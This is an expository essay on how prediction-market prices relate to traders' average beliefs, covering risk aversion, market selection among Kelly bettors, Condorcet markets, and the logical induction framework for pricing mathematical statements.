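- On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought him the likelier winner. For each of several utility functions and shapes of belief distribution, they worked out which distribution would produce both numbers. Its average was always between 0.54 and 0.59.
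- In an online contest, about 1,300 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning American football matches. Prices on a betting exchange were close to the players' average estimate but slightly further from ½. A γ of 5 fitted the prices best.
- In a consumer survey, people gave the probability that a share fund would rise by at least 10% in a year. Their answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Prices implied by stock options matched these beliefs best with a γ of 1 or 2.

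The people who gave these opinions weren't necessarily the traders, and the contest results exclude the 40% of players who most often answered 0 or 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz don't consider the exercise a robust way to measure risk aversion. But it is evidence against Manski's model, which predicts larger gaps.

Their reply is convincing for events of middling probability on which opinions differ moderately. Someone who reads a price of 0.55 as the traders' average belief will seldom be far wrong. The reply is much weaker for rare events, and they warn practitioners about prices close to $0 or $1. In the last row of the table of pairs above, the prices differ by less than ten cents, but the highest is ten times the lowest. That difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure.

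### When the price equals the average belief

He and Treich replaced these simulations with exact conditions, for traders who share a utility function and have equal wealth:

- The price equals the average belief for every distribution of beliefs if and only if utility is logarithmic.
- Provided the equilibrium is unique, the price equals the average for every risk-averse utility function if and only if the distribution of beliefs is symmetric about ½.

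The second condition works because swapping the event with its opposite then changes nothing, so both contracts must cost 50 cents. The first is needed even when traders disagree only slightly. If demand is not linear in belief near the price, an optimist and an equally strong pessimist will want to trade different amounts, and the price has to move to balance them. Demand is linear only if 1/u′(w), the reciprocal of marginal utility, is linear in wealth, which makes u logarithmic. A later version of the paper, *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017), again presents logarithmic utility as the necessary and sufficient condition.

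If beliefs are symmetric about some other average, the curvature of 1/u′ determines the direction of the error. When 1/u′ is concave, as it is for γ below 1, the price lies between the average and ½, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. This is the usual bias at racetracks. When 1/u′ is convex, the bias is reversed. Gjerstad had proved most of this for the γ family, and had pointed out that the racetrack bias can therefore arise even among risk-averse bettors. The pattern can fail when beliefs are asymmetric. If three quarters of traders believe the probability is 0.1, the rest believe it is 0.9, and γ is ½, the average belief is 0.30 but the price is 0.27, so the longshot is too cheap.

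With more than two outcomes, the price of one can depend on disagreement about the others. Suppose two traders with constant and equal risk aversion both give candidate X a probability of 0.5. The first gives Y 0.05 and Z 0.45, and the second gives Y 0.45 and Z 0.05. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15, so X costs 62.5 cents after the means are rescaled to sum to 1. If the market offered only a contract on X and one against X, each would cost 50 cents. Varian claimed in a 1985 paper that the price of a claim on a state depends only on beliefs about that state, and He and Treich use an example of this kind to correct him. With logarithmic utility, each price is the average belief about its own outcome, so disagreement about the others doesn't affect it.

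All of these results assume that traders don't learn from the price. In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin study that question in laboratory markets. They count this assumption, along with specific risk preferences, among the restrictive ones behind reading a price as an average belief, and note that its validity depends on the kind of market.

### Markets compared with formulas

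Someone who wants the average of ten people's probabilities could ask for them and calculate it. Pennock and Wellman's main argument for using a market instead is that a formula relies on honest answers, whereas traders lose money if they act on probabilities they don't hold. A market also needs no subsidy, since the losers pay the winners. But the argument about honesty assumes that traders take the price as given. In a market as small as A and B's, each trader could gain by influencing the price, as A could in the betting pool.

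Manski prefers surveys. A survey can cover a random sample of people instead of those who choose to trade, and it shows how much they disagree, which a price can't. Researchers can encourage careful, honest answers by paying respondents with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn most by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

Another difference is that the weights in a market have an exact meaning, as shares of the group's risk tolerance or of its wealth. The statistician Simon French objected to opinion pools in 1985 because nobody can say what the weights mean. To call one expert twice as good as another, he wrote, is "a figure of speech, not an arithmetic statement". The market interpretation answers his objection as he put it, but it doesn't show that the weights are good ones. Pennock and Wellman suggest that low risk aversion expresses confidence,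 but a reckless person may be poorly informed. French also worried that experts' opinions may be correlated, and the market weights don't adjust for that.

Some problems affect every way of combining beliefs. Two properties seem reasonable to ask of a pool:

- Its probability for an event should depend only on people's probabilities for that event. The linear pool has this property. The logarithmic pool doesn't, as the three candidates show.
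- When everyone receives the same evidence, it should make no difference whether they update and then pool, or pool and then update. The logarithmic pool has this property. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event happens triples A's odds, B's odds and the pool's odds. The linear pool lacks it. A moves to 0.82 and B to 0.96, which average 0.89, but updating the original average of 0.75 gives 0.90.

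With three or more outcomes, a pool must copy one person's beliefs if it has both properties and gives zero probability to anything everyone rules out. A market with logarithmic utility can handle shared evidence only because its weights change. If A and B have already traded, the evidence makes B's contracts more valuable and raises her share of the wealth from 50% to 56%. The average of their new probabilities, weighted by wealth, is then exactly 0.90.

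In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that one member must dictate a group's probabilities if the group meets three conditions. It derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their values, it adopts any probabilities on which they all agree, and it never rejects an option in favour of one that every member likes less. To see the difficulty, suppose one person thinks rain is 90% likely, another thinks it is 10% likely, and a bookmaker offers them a bet in which the winner gains $1 and the loser pays $2. Each expects to gain 70 cents, so both want the bet. But together they lose a dollar whatever the weather, so a group that values their money equally should refuse it, whatever probability it gives to rain.

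This conflict does not arise as long as people use the market only to trade. It returns if someone takes the price as the group's belief and combines it with the group's values to choose a policy.

### Markets and majority votes

*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) compares markets with votes as ways for a group to answer a yes-or-no question. It uses the setting of the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on how often majorities are right. Each juror receives an independent signal and knows the probability r, above ½, that it is correct. Because the two answers are equally likely at first, she assigns probability r to the one her signal favours. In an election she votes for that answer, while in a market she trades on her probability and the group adopts the answer with the higher price.

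If jurors are risk-neutral and have equal budgets, the market always gives the same answer as a simple majority vote. By Manski's condition, a price above ½ means that more than half of the jurors assign the answer a probability above the price, so a majority favours it. If jurors have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, the price is the average of their probabilities. Each juror moves this average away from ½ in proportion to r − ½, so the market gives the same answer as a vote in which each juror has weight 2r − 1.

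Neither set of weights is the best possible. The weighted vote that is right most often gives each juror a weight of log(r/(1 − r)). Airiau and colleagues show that the decisions of a market whose jurors have logarithmic utility come to match this vote as a tax takes an ever larger share of the winnings, because jurors then make very small bets in proportion to differences in log odds. Jurors with constant and equal risk aversion would reach the same decisions without a tax, because their market price is the logarithmic pool, which is above ½ exactly when their average log odds are positive.

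In one of their examples, five jurors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first and the last receive signals for "guilty" and the others for "innocent". The last column of the table gives the probability that each method is right over all possible signals.

| Jurors' attitude to risk | Weight in the matching vote | Price of "guilty" | Verdict | Probability of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
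| Risk-neutral | 1 | 0.40 | innocent | 81.6% |
| Logarithmic utility | 2r − 1 | 0.52 | guilty | 89.8% |
| Constant risk aversion | log(r/(1 − r)) | 0.55 | guilty | 90.0% |

The best weights here amount to always following the most accurate juror, and logarithmic utility does almost as well. In a market, nobody has to know each juror's accuracy in advance, because jurors reveal it through the size of their bets. The price is still a poor estimate of the probability of guilt. The signals are independent, so the odds multiply, and the five signals together make guilt 72% likely.

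## Wealth as a record of accuracy, 1992–2026

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested that a wealth-weighted average of beliefs may be a good forecast if the richer traders got rich by being accurate. Whether they did depends on what happens when the same people trade repeatedly, so that the winners of one round have more money to bet in the next.

### Betting as Bayesian updating

A Kelly bettor is a trader who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, as John Kelly proposed in 1956. She stakes only part of her wealth on each bet. Staking everything on each favourable bet would maximise her expected profit, but a single loss would ruin her, and over many bets a loss is almost certain.

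Suppose A and B, who give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, are Kelly bettors with $100 each. As before, B buys 80 contracts from A at 75 cents each. If the event happens, A has $80 and B has $120. Their wealth shares are now 0.4 and 0.6, so the next round's price is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78. If it doesn't happen, A has $160, B has $40, and the next price is 0.66.

In general, suppose a Kelly bettor gives the event a probability of p and its price is q. By the previous section's formula for trades under logarithmic utility, a round multiplies her wealth by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. In both cases, the factor is her probability for the outcome divided by its price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that this update follows Bayes's rule. An observer who is sure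 that either A or B has the right probability, and thinks the two equally likely to be right, gives the event a probability of 0.75. When it happens, she multiplies her probability that A is right by 0.6/0.75 and her probability that B is right by 0.9/0.75, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. Her probabilities for the two hypotheses always equal the traders' wealth shares, and her probability for the event always equals the price.

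Neither A nor B has to learn anything for this to work. In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the richest traders were those with beliefs near ⅔. Wealth had the same distribution as the beliefs of a Bayesian who initially thought every frequency equally likely and saw the same 15 results.

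### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

The observer's reasoning assumes that one of the traders is right, but all of them may be wrong. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore also compare the price with the best trader's record, whatever that record is. They score forecasts by log loss, which adds up log(1/r) over all rounds, where r is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Let L be the log loss of the market's prices, Lᵢ that of trader i, and wᵢ her initial share of the wealth. Then, for any sequence of outcomes,

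L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ).

Each round multiplies her share of the wealth by the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by that outcome's price, so her final share is wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). No share can exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives the bound L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With A and B, the total log loss of the prices can't exceed the better trader's by more than log 2, about 0.69, however many rounds they play. If the event happens ten times in a row, B's log loss is 1.05, the prices' log loss is 1.73, and the price has risen to 0.89. The bound still holds if traders change their beliefs between rounds, or if an adversary picks the outcomes to make the prices' log loss as high as possible. Logical induction, the subject of the next section, also shifts wealth between traders.

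The guarantee is weaker when the best forecaster starts out poor. If she starts with a millionth of the total wealth, the bound allows an extra loss of 13.8, about what a forecaster loses by giving twenty events in a row a probability of ½. The guarantee also assumes that she bets as Kelly recommends. Someone who predicts well but bets badly can lose her money to a Kelly bettor who predicts less accurately, and the price may then become less accurate.

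### Who survives in a complete market

Economists had argued informally for such a process since at least the 1960s. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) quote Paul Cootner, who wrote in 1964 that consistently better forecasters would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". They call this idea the market selection hypothesis, and published their first analysis of it in 1992. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they found that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody does this, the traders who prosper need not be the most accurate.

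Attitudes to risk stop mattering if traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni showed for one class of economies that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those traders survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation, and so to every equilibrium of a complete market, provided total consumption stays within fixed bounds.

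The reason lies in the formula for state prices. In a complete market, a trader's probability for a history of events, times her marginal utility after it, is proportional to the price of a claim on that history. Everyone faces the same price, so for two equally patient traders

u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = k · π₁(h)/π₂(h),

where h is the history, c₁ and c₂ are what the two consume after it, and k is a constant. Suppose trader 2 gives the actual history a probability that keeps shrinking relative to trader 1's. Her marginal utility must then grow without limit, because trader 1 can't consume more than the bounded total and so his marginal utility can't fall to zero. Her consumption therefore shrinks to zero, whatever the shape of her utility function.

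If the event has the same true probability ρ in every round, what matters about a belief π is its relative entropy,

I(π) = ρ log(ρ/π) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − π)).

I(π) is how much more log loss per round someone who believes π incurs, on average, than someone who knows ρ. It is zero only if π = ρ. Let β be a trader's discount factor, the weight she puts on utility one period later relative to utility now. Her survival index is log β − I(π). Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning her consumption tends to zero.

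Suppose ρ is 0.7. The relative entropy is 0.022 for A's belief and 0.154 for B's, so if they are equally patient, B vanishes. If both are Kelly bettors, A's wealth typically grows by about 14% a round relative to B's. B would win only if A's discount factor were less than about 88% of B's.

If total consumption is unbounded, a trader with correct beliefs can lose to one with incorrect beliefs. When consumption grows by a factor of e^g each period and traders have the utility function w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) of the previous section, the survival index gains the term (1 − γ)g. If the economy grows by more than about 2.2% a period, a trader with γ = 2 who correctly puts the probability at 0.7 then loses to one with logarithmic utility who puts it at 0.6. Blume and Easley explain that γ matters because it determines how willing traders are to exchange consumption now for consumption later.

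### High returns and survival

In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues argued that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher expected returns than accurate ones, because they take more risk. This is true, but higher expected returns don't keep them in the market. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a dollar bet on the correct side returns two. Each round, one bettor puts 60% of her wealth on heads and the rest on tails. Another, who thinks heads is 90% likely, puts 90% on heads and the rest on tails. The second has a higher average return, 16% a round against 4%, but it comes from rare runs of luck. Over a long series of tosses, the second almost surely loses at a rate of about 25% a round, while the first gains about 2%.

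De Long and colleagues had already answered this point in a 1991 paper, arguing that a few lucky traders could keep the group as a whole rich. Blume and Easley trace this conclusion to the order in which De Long and colleagues take two limits, letting the number of traders become infinite before letting time pass. In any market with finitely many traders, the group's share of the wealth eventually vanishes.

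*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) revisits whether less rational traders persist, using a model in which successful strategies spread as in biological evolution. The outcome depends on how the types of trader affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. Blume and Easley had objected that the equations in earlier models of this kind came from game theory and had little to do with how traders learn from each other.

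Incomplete markets are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two traders start equally rich and can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money each period. The first knows this, while the second always thinks it will triple. They have the same utility function, which leads her to save a quarter of her wealth each period and him to save three eighths of his. His wealth relative to hers therefore grows by half each period, and after ten periods she has less than 2% of their combined wealth. If they could trade a security for each possible return, she could bet against his optimism and win his money. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but an optimist getting rich by saving too much doesn't seem far-fetched.

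### The best trader and the best combination

Even in a complete market, one trader ends up with the wealth, though a mixture of traders' beliefs may give the best available forecast. When ρ is 0.7, the market of A and B starts with a price of 0.75, which is 0.05 too high. As B loses wealth, the price falls to 0.60, which is 0.10 too low. The price would be exactly right if A held two thirds of the wealth and B one third, but nothing keeps their shares at those levels. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, conclude that a market can be no better informed than its fittest trader.

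If ρ is about 0.774, A's and B's beliefs have equal relative entropy. Both then survive, but the price never settles and keeps returning close to both 0.6 and 0.9.

Concentrated wealth also slows the market's adjustment. Let ρ be 0.7 again, and suppose A has 99.9% of the money when a newcomer arrives who correctly believes the probability is 0.7. She needs about 320 rounds to acquire half of the money, which would take more than a thousand years if the event were an American presidential election. Past success can also delay the market's response to a change. If the true probability is 0.6 for 100 rounds and then jumps to 0.9, A has become so rich that B typically needs almost 140 more rounds to catch up, and the price stays close to 0.6 for most of that time.

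Siemroth (2014), in *Why prediction markets work*, gives a reason to worry less about wealth inequality. Traders with more money gain more from good information, so they have a stronger incentive to acquire it, and a few of them can move the price towards the truth. This helps only if traders can buy the information and know to look for it, and the newcomer's problem is that A doesn't know there is anything to learn.

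### Traders who partly follow the price

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly bet, because full Kelly bets make their wealth swing too much. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as making a full Kelly bet with the belief λp + (1 − λ)q, where p is the trader's own probability and q is the market price. Moving one's belief toward the price in this way is often wise. In an online sports forecasting contest they cite, the plain average of all forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants.

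In Manski's one-round model, traders who move part of the way towards the price leave it unchanged. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) proves that over many rounds such traders can make the price more accurate than any of their own opinions. In its example, the true probability is 0.5, and two traders with logarithmic utility hold fixed opinions of 0.4 and 0.7. The outcome depends on how much weight each trader gives her own opinion. The second and third cases come from an earlier version of the paper (Dindo and Massari, 2019).

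| Weight on own opinion, trader 1 (0.4) | Weight on own opinion, trader 2 (0.7) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Trader 2 vanishes and the price goes to 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Trader 2 vanishes and the price goes to 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Both survive, but prices are no more accurate than 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Both survive, and prices are more accurate than 0.4 |

In the last case, neither trader can end up with all the wealth. If trader 1 had nearly all of it, the price would be about 0.4 and trader 2 would act on a belief of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46. That is closer to the truth than 0.4, so trader 2 would gain. If trader 2 had nearly all the wealth, trader 1 would gain by acting on a belief of 0.64, which is closer to the truth than 0.7. The price therefore tends to return to about 0.49, where the two are equally accurate.

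Dindo and Massari prove that as the weights on private opinions shrink towards zero, the price becomes as accurate as the truth. The weights can't all be zero, because then any price would be an equilibrium. Small weights also make wealth move slowly, so a bad starting price may last a long time. The opinions must lie on both sides of the truth, so deferring to the price doesn't help a market made up entirely of optimists.

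Traders' attitudes to risk can matter too. The theorem holds for traders who follow the market price if γ is at least 1. In a simulation from the 2019 version, four traders had γ = ½ and opinions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. In one run, the two moderates prevailed and the price was more accurate than any of the four opinions. In another, the extremists had early luck and drove the moderates out, and the price was less accurate than the best opinion.

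### Learning rules in competition

The traders discussed so far have fixed opinions. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) examine which ways of learning from results survive the same selection. They define a trader's regret as her log loss minus that of the best fixed probability in hindsight. The logarithm of the ratio between two Kelly bettors' wealth equals the difference between their regrets plus a constant, so a trader survives only if her regret stays within some constant of every rival's.

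Surviving in the market takes more than regret per round that tends to zero, which computer scientists usually count as success. They have algorithms that meet this standard because their regret after T rounds is at most a multiple of log T, whatever the outcomes. But a Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth has an expected regret that never exceeds a fixed bound, so she drives such an algorithm out of the market.

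If a Bayesian's list of hypotheses omits the truth, however, the algorithm drives her out, even if her best hypothesis is only slightly wrong. With an error of ε, she can expect to keep more than half of the wealth for at most about 1/ε² rounds against a Bayesian whose list includes the truth, and for about 1/ε⁴ rounds against a slower learner whose regret grows like √T over T rounds. For an error of 0.01, these are on the order of ten thousand and a hundred million rounds, so in practice a slightly wrong Bayesian may do well for as long as anyone observes the market.

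Easley and colleagues propose a trader who bets as a Bayesian while also running one of the algorithms, and who switches to it permanently if her own record falls too far behind. Her expected regret stays bounded if her list includes the truth, and her regret per round still tends to zero if it doesn't. As in the earlier work on selection, they assume that traders ignore their own effect on prices. This assumption becomes harder to defend as one trader acquires most of the wealth.

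## Building a reasoner's beliefs from a market fixed point, 2016–2026

In a market of Kelly bettors, the price updates as a Bayesian's probability would, even though no bettor changes her beliefs. A single reasoner could therefore form beliefs by simulating a market of simple traders and adopting its prices. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed such a reasoner at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group in Berkeley. Its simulated traders bet on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

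Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about mathematics. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly give φ a probability of 10%.

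### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

Each day, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, and anyone may buy or sell shares in the statement at that price. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every statement that can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters.

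Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, so shares can't simply pay out when a proof appears. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that this rule would create a market in provability. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares in every plausible world. A plausible world on day n labels each statement true or false, respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem on that day's list true. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

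A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A reasoner whose prices meet the criterion is a logical inductor.

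For example, a reasoner who always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents fails. A trader can buy one share a day. Its possible losses stop growing once the proof appears, and after that it gains 50 cents every day.

The criterion relaxes the "Dutch book" argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who held that rational people should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Anyone unsure of a theorem fails that test, because a bookmaker who knows the proof can offer such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient algorithm can keep finding them.

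### Prices for one day

A trader's strategy for a day is a rule that turns the prices up to and including that day into an order. The rule must be a continuous function of the prices. Let xⱼ(p) be the number of shares of statement j that the traders together order at today's prices p, with sales counted as negative. They trade only finitely many statements a day, so the relevant price lists form a cube, in which each price runs from 0 to 1 separately. Now adjust each price by the rule

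fⱼ(p) = pⱼ + xⱼ(p), replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is above 1.

This is a continuous function from the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some price list p* unchanged. If the traders are buying statement j at p*, the rule adds to its price, and the price can stay the same only if it is already 1. Likewise, they sell only statements priced at 0. Nobody can profit by buying at $1 or selling at $0, so the combined order makes no profit in any world. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes the prices in p* as a trader's "fair prices".

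Suppose two traders, A and B, trade shares in one statement. At price p, A orders 0.6 − p shares and B orders 0.9 − p shares, so their combined order is 1.5 − 2p.

| Price | A's order | B's order | Combined order | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The fixed point is 0.75, where B buys what A sells. If B's orders were three times as large, the fixed point would be 0.825. Two bettors with logarithmic utility produced the same prices in an earlier section, 0.75 when they were equally rich and 0.825 when B was three times as rich as A.

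On day n, the reasoner searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined order can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Such a list exists because the order changes continuously near the fixed point. The reasoner can check each list in finite time, since only the truth or falsity of the statements in the order matters. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't find the fixed point, since a price of 0.50 leads to 1 and then back to 0.50.

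### Merging all the traders

These prices protect the reasoner from one combined order. To protect it from every efficient trader, Garrabrant and colleagues merge them all into one:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. Running each program only up to its limit gives a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. Trader k joins the market on day k.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars. If an order could make it lose more than it has left in some plausible world, scale the order down. For example, suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has lost 60 cents in some world, and today's order could lose another 80 cents there. It may then place only half the order.
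3. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget b, multiply the orders of trader k's copy by 2^(−k−b), and add them all up.
4. Each day, set prices against this merged trader as above.

The merged trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar in any world. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses would be bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget would never have to reduce its orders, and that copy's gains would grow without limit. The weights ensure that all the other copies together lose at most $2, so the merged trader's gains would also grow without limit, contradicting the $1 bound.

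The budgets let traders that have made money place larger orders, so successful traders gain influence, as accurate Kelly bettors do. Unlike a Kelly bettor, a trader here doesn't need an opinion about whether a statement is true. If φ and "not not φ" have different prices, it can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without knowing what φ means.

### Comparison with the 1954 proof

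The fixed point has a property that Arrow and Debreu would have recognised. Write x* for the combined order at p*. Since the traders buy only at a price of 1 and sell only at 0,

p · x* ≤ p* · x* for every price list p in the cube.

So p* makes the order as expensive as possible, as the price-setting participant of 1954 tries to do. Arrow and Debreu applied their inequality to the corners of the simplex to show that no good is over-demanded. Each corner of the cube is a world, a possible combination of true and false statements, so applying the inequality there shows that the order costs at least as much as it is worth in any world.

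| | Arrow and Debreu | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to prices | Best affordable bundles and most profitable plans | Orders from any continuous rule |
| Possible prices | A simplex, where prices sum to 1 | A cube, where each price lies between 0 and 1 |
| Price-setting | An imaginary participant maximises the value of excess demand | The adjustment rule has the same effect at its fixed point |
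| Budget identity | Walras's law | Each order is worth exactly what it costs at the day's prices |
| Fixed-point theorem | Kakutani's | Brouwer's |
| Result | Any surplus good is free | Unmatched purchases cost $1 and unmatched sales earn nothing |
| Time | One equilibrium | A new fixed point every day |

Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, whereas Arrow and Debreu had to derive continuity from assumptions about tastes and endowments. Without continuity, suitable prices may not exist. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys a share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The trader profits at every price, because χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. If the trader instead shifts steadily from buying one share to selling one as the price rises from 49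 to 51 cents, it trades nothing at 50 cents and makes no profit. Defensive forecasting, an older statistical method, also uses continuity to find forecasts that a bettor can't beat.

The traders don't maximise utility, and they start with a budget of money but no goods. The fixed point is therefore an equilibrium in a weaker sense than Arrow and Debreu's. For example, it can't be Pareto optimal, because the traders have no preferences.

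### What a logical inductor learns

The main theorems about logical inductors share a method of proof. If a reasoner lacked some desirable property, a simple trader could exploit it.

The price of every statement converges, because a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. The limits obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.

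A logical inductor also learns patterns long before the theorem prover confirms them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't imply this in general. For each n, let φₙ be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long it would take to run the program. Otherwise, a trader could buy one share of φₙ when its price is below 99 cents, wait for the proof, and then start again. It would never risk more than a dollar and would gain at least a cent each time, so it would exploit any market where such prices kept appearing.

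Other theorems concern statements that the reasoner can't settle in time:

- If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the probability that one of them is a 7 approaches 10%.
- Among statements to which the reasoner gives about 80%, about 80% are true, provided this fraction settles down.
- If exactly one of several statements must be true, and the reasoner meets a sequence of such groups, the prices in each new group come to sum to 1.
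- A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute keeps a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on, risking at most a dollar for an unlimited possible gain.

The reasoner can have accurate beliefs about itself. Suppose each day there is a new statement that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. The prices approach 80 cents, eventually so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it. The reasoner's current probabilities also approach its expectation of its own later ones.

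The reasoner comes to trust its axioms in a limited way. On day n, it assigns a probability to the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction that uses f(n) or fewer symbols. For any computable function f, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But the probability it assigns to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction at all stays below 1, even in the limit.

### Cost and criticisms

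Garrabrant and colleagues call their theory "ultimately impractical". If the day's orders involve 30 statements, the reasoner has to consider more than a billion combinations of true and false for each candidate price list. The number of traders grows daily, and there is no limit on how many price lists the reasoner may have to try.

A faster algorithm could not remove all of the delay. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. For any statement, one could then search simultaneously for a proof and for a price that breaks this guarantee. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement converges to less than 1. The searches would therefore decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do.

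The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If a logical inductor sets every price to zero on day 23 and then returns to its normal prices, it still meets the criterion. I think this is the most serious limitation of the criterion as a standard of good reasoning, since someone making a decision on day 23 gets no assurance from what happens in the limit.

A trader could exploit even the final prices if the reasoner posted them from the start. Roughly speaking, the trader could build a longer and longer conjunction by taking undecidable statements φ one at a time, adding whichever of φ and "not φ" makes the conjunction cheaper, and buying one share at each step. The price at least halves each time, so the trader spends at most a dollar, but its gains have no limit in a world where every conjunction is true. A logical inductor, unlike a reasoner with fixed prices,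 can raise its prices in response to such purchases. This exploit has little practical importance, because no program can compute the final prices.

Nobody can direct the reasoner to think about a particular question. It never becomes certain of a general law by checking instances, although no computable reasoner can do this for every true law while keeping its beliefs coherent in the limit. Once Fermat's last theorem is on the list of proved statements, the criterion does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if the theorem were false.

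*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* outlines a variant for questions of this last kind, with separate prices under each assumption. It aims to show that, for any bet by the merged trader, the set of price lists that satisfy certain axioms and make the bet unwinnable meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. This makes the variant closer to the 1954 proof.

### Every logical inductor as a market

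In the 2016 construction, the reasoner takes the other side of any order that the traders don't match among themselves. But one can also represent any logical inductor, however it works internally, as a market in which traders deal only with one another.

Let T be the merged trader, and add a trader M that always places the opposite order. All orders then cancel at any prices, so the test is whether M can afford its trades. M loses what T gains. If no efficient trader exploits the prices, T's gains have an upper limit, and M can trade forever with a finite budget above that limit. If some efficient trader does exploit them, so does T, and M eventually goes bankrupt.

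The result restates the criterion, but it doesn't show that every good reasoner contains a market. Since M cancels T's orders at all prices, the market clears at all prices and doesn't determine the reasoner's beliefs. M could instead place a fixed order each day, the opposite of what T would order at the reasoner's own prices. The market would then clear at those prices for a less trivial reason, but whoever designed M would already have to know those prices.

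### Which logic a market yields

Plausible worlds obey classical logic, in which exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true. The definition of exploitation builds this in, so the two prices come to sum to $1. Abram Demski, whose earlier framework for assigning probabilities to statements was used by Garrabrant and colleagues, concludes that logical induction provides no independent support for classical logic or probability theory. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that either φ or "not φ" must hold. In that version the two prices need not sum to $1, but conditioning on "φ or not φ" recovers the classical probabilities.

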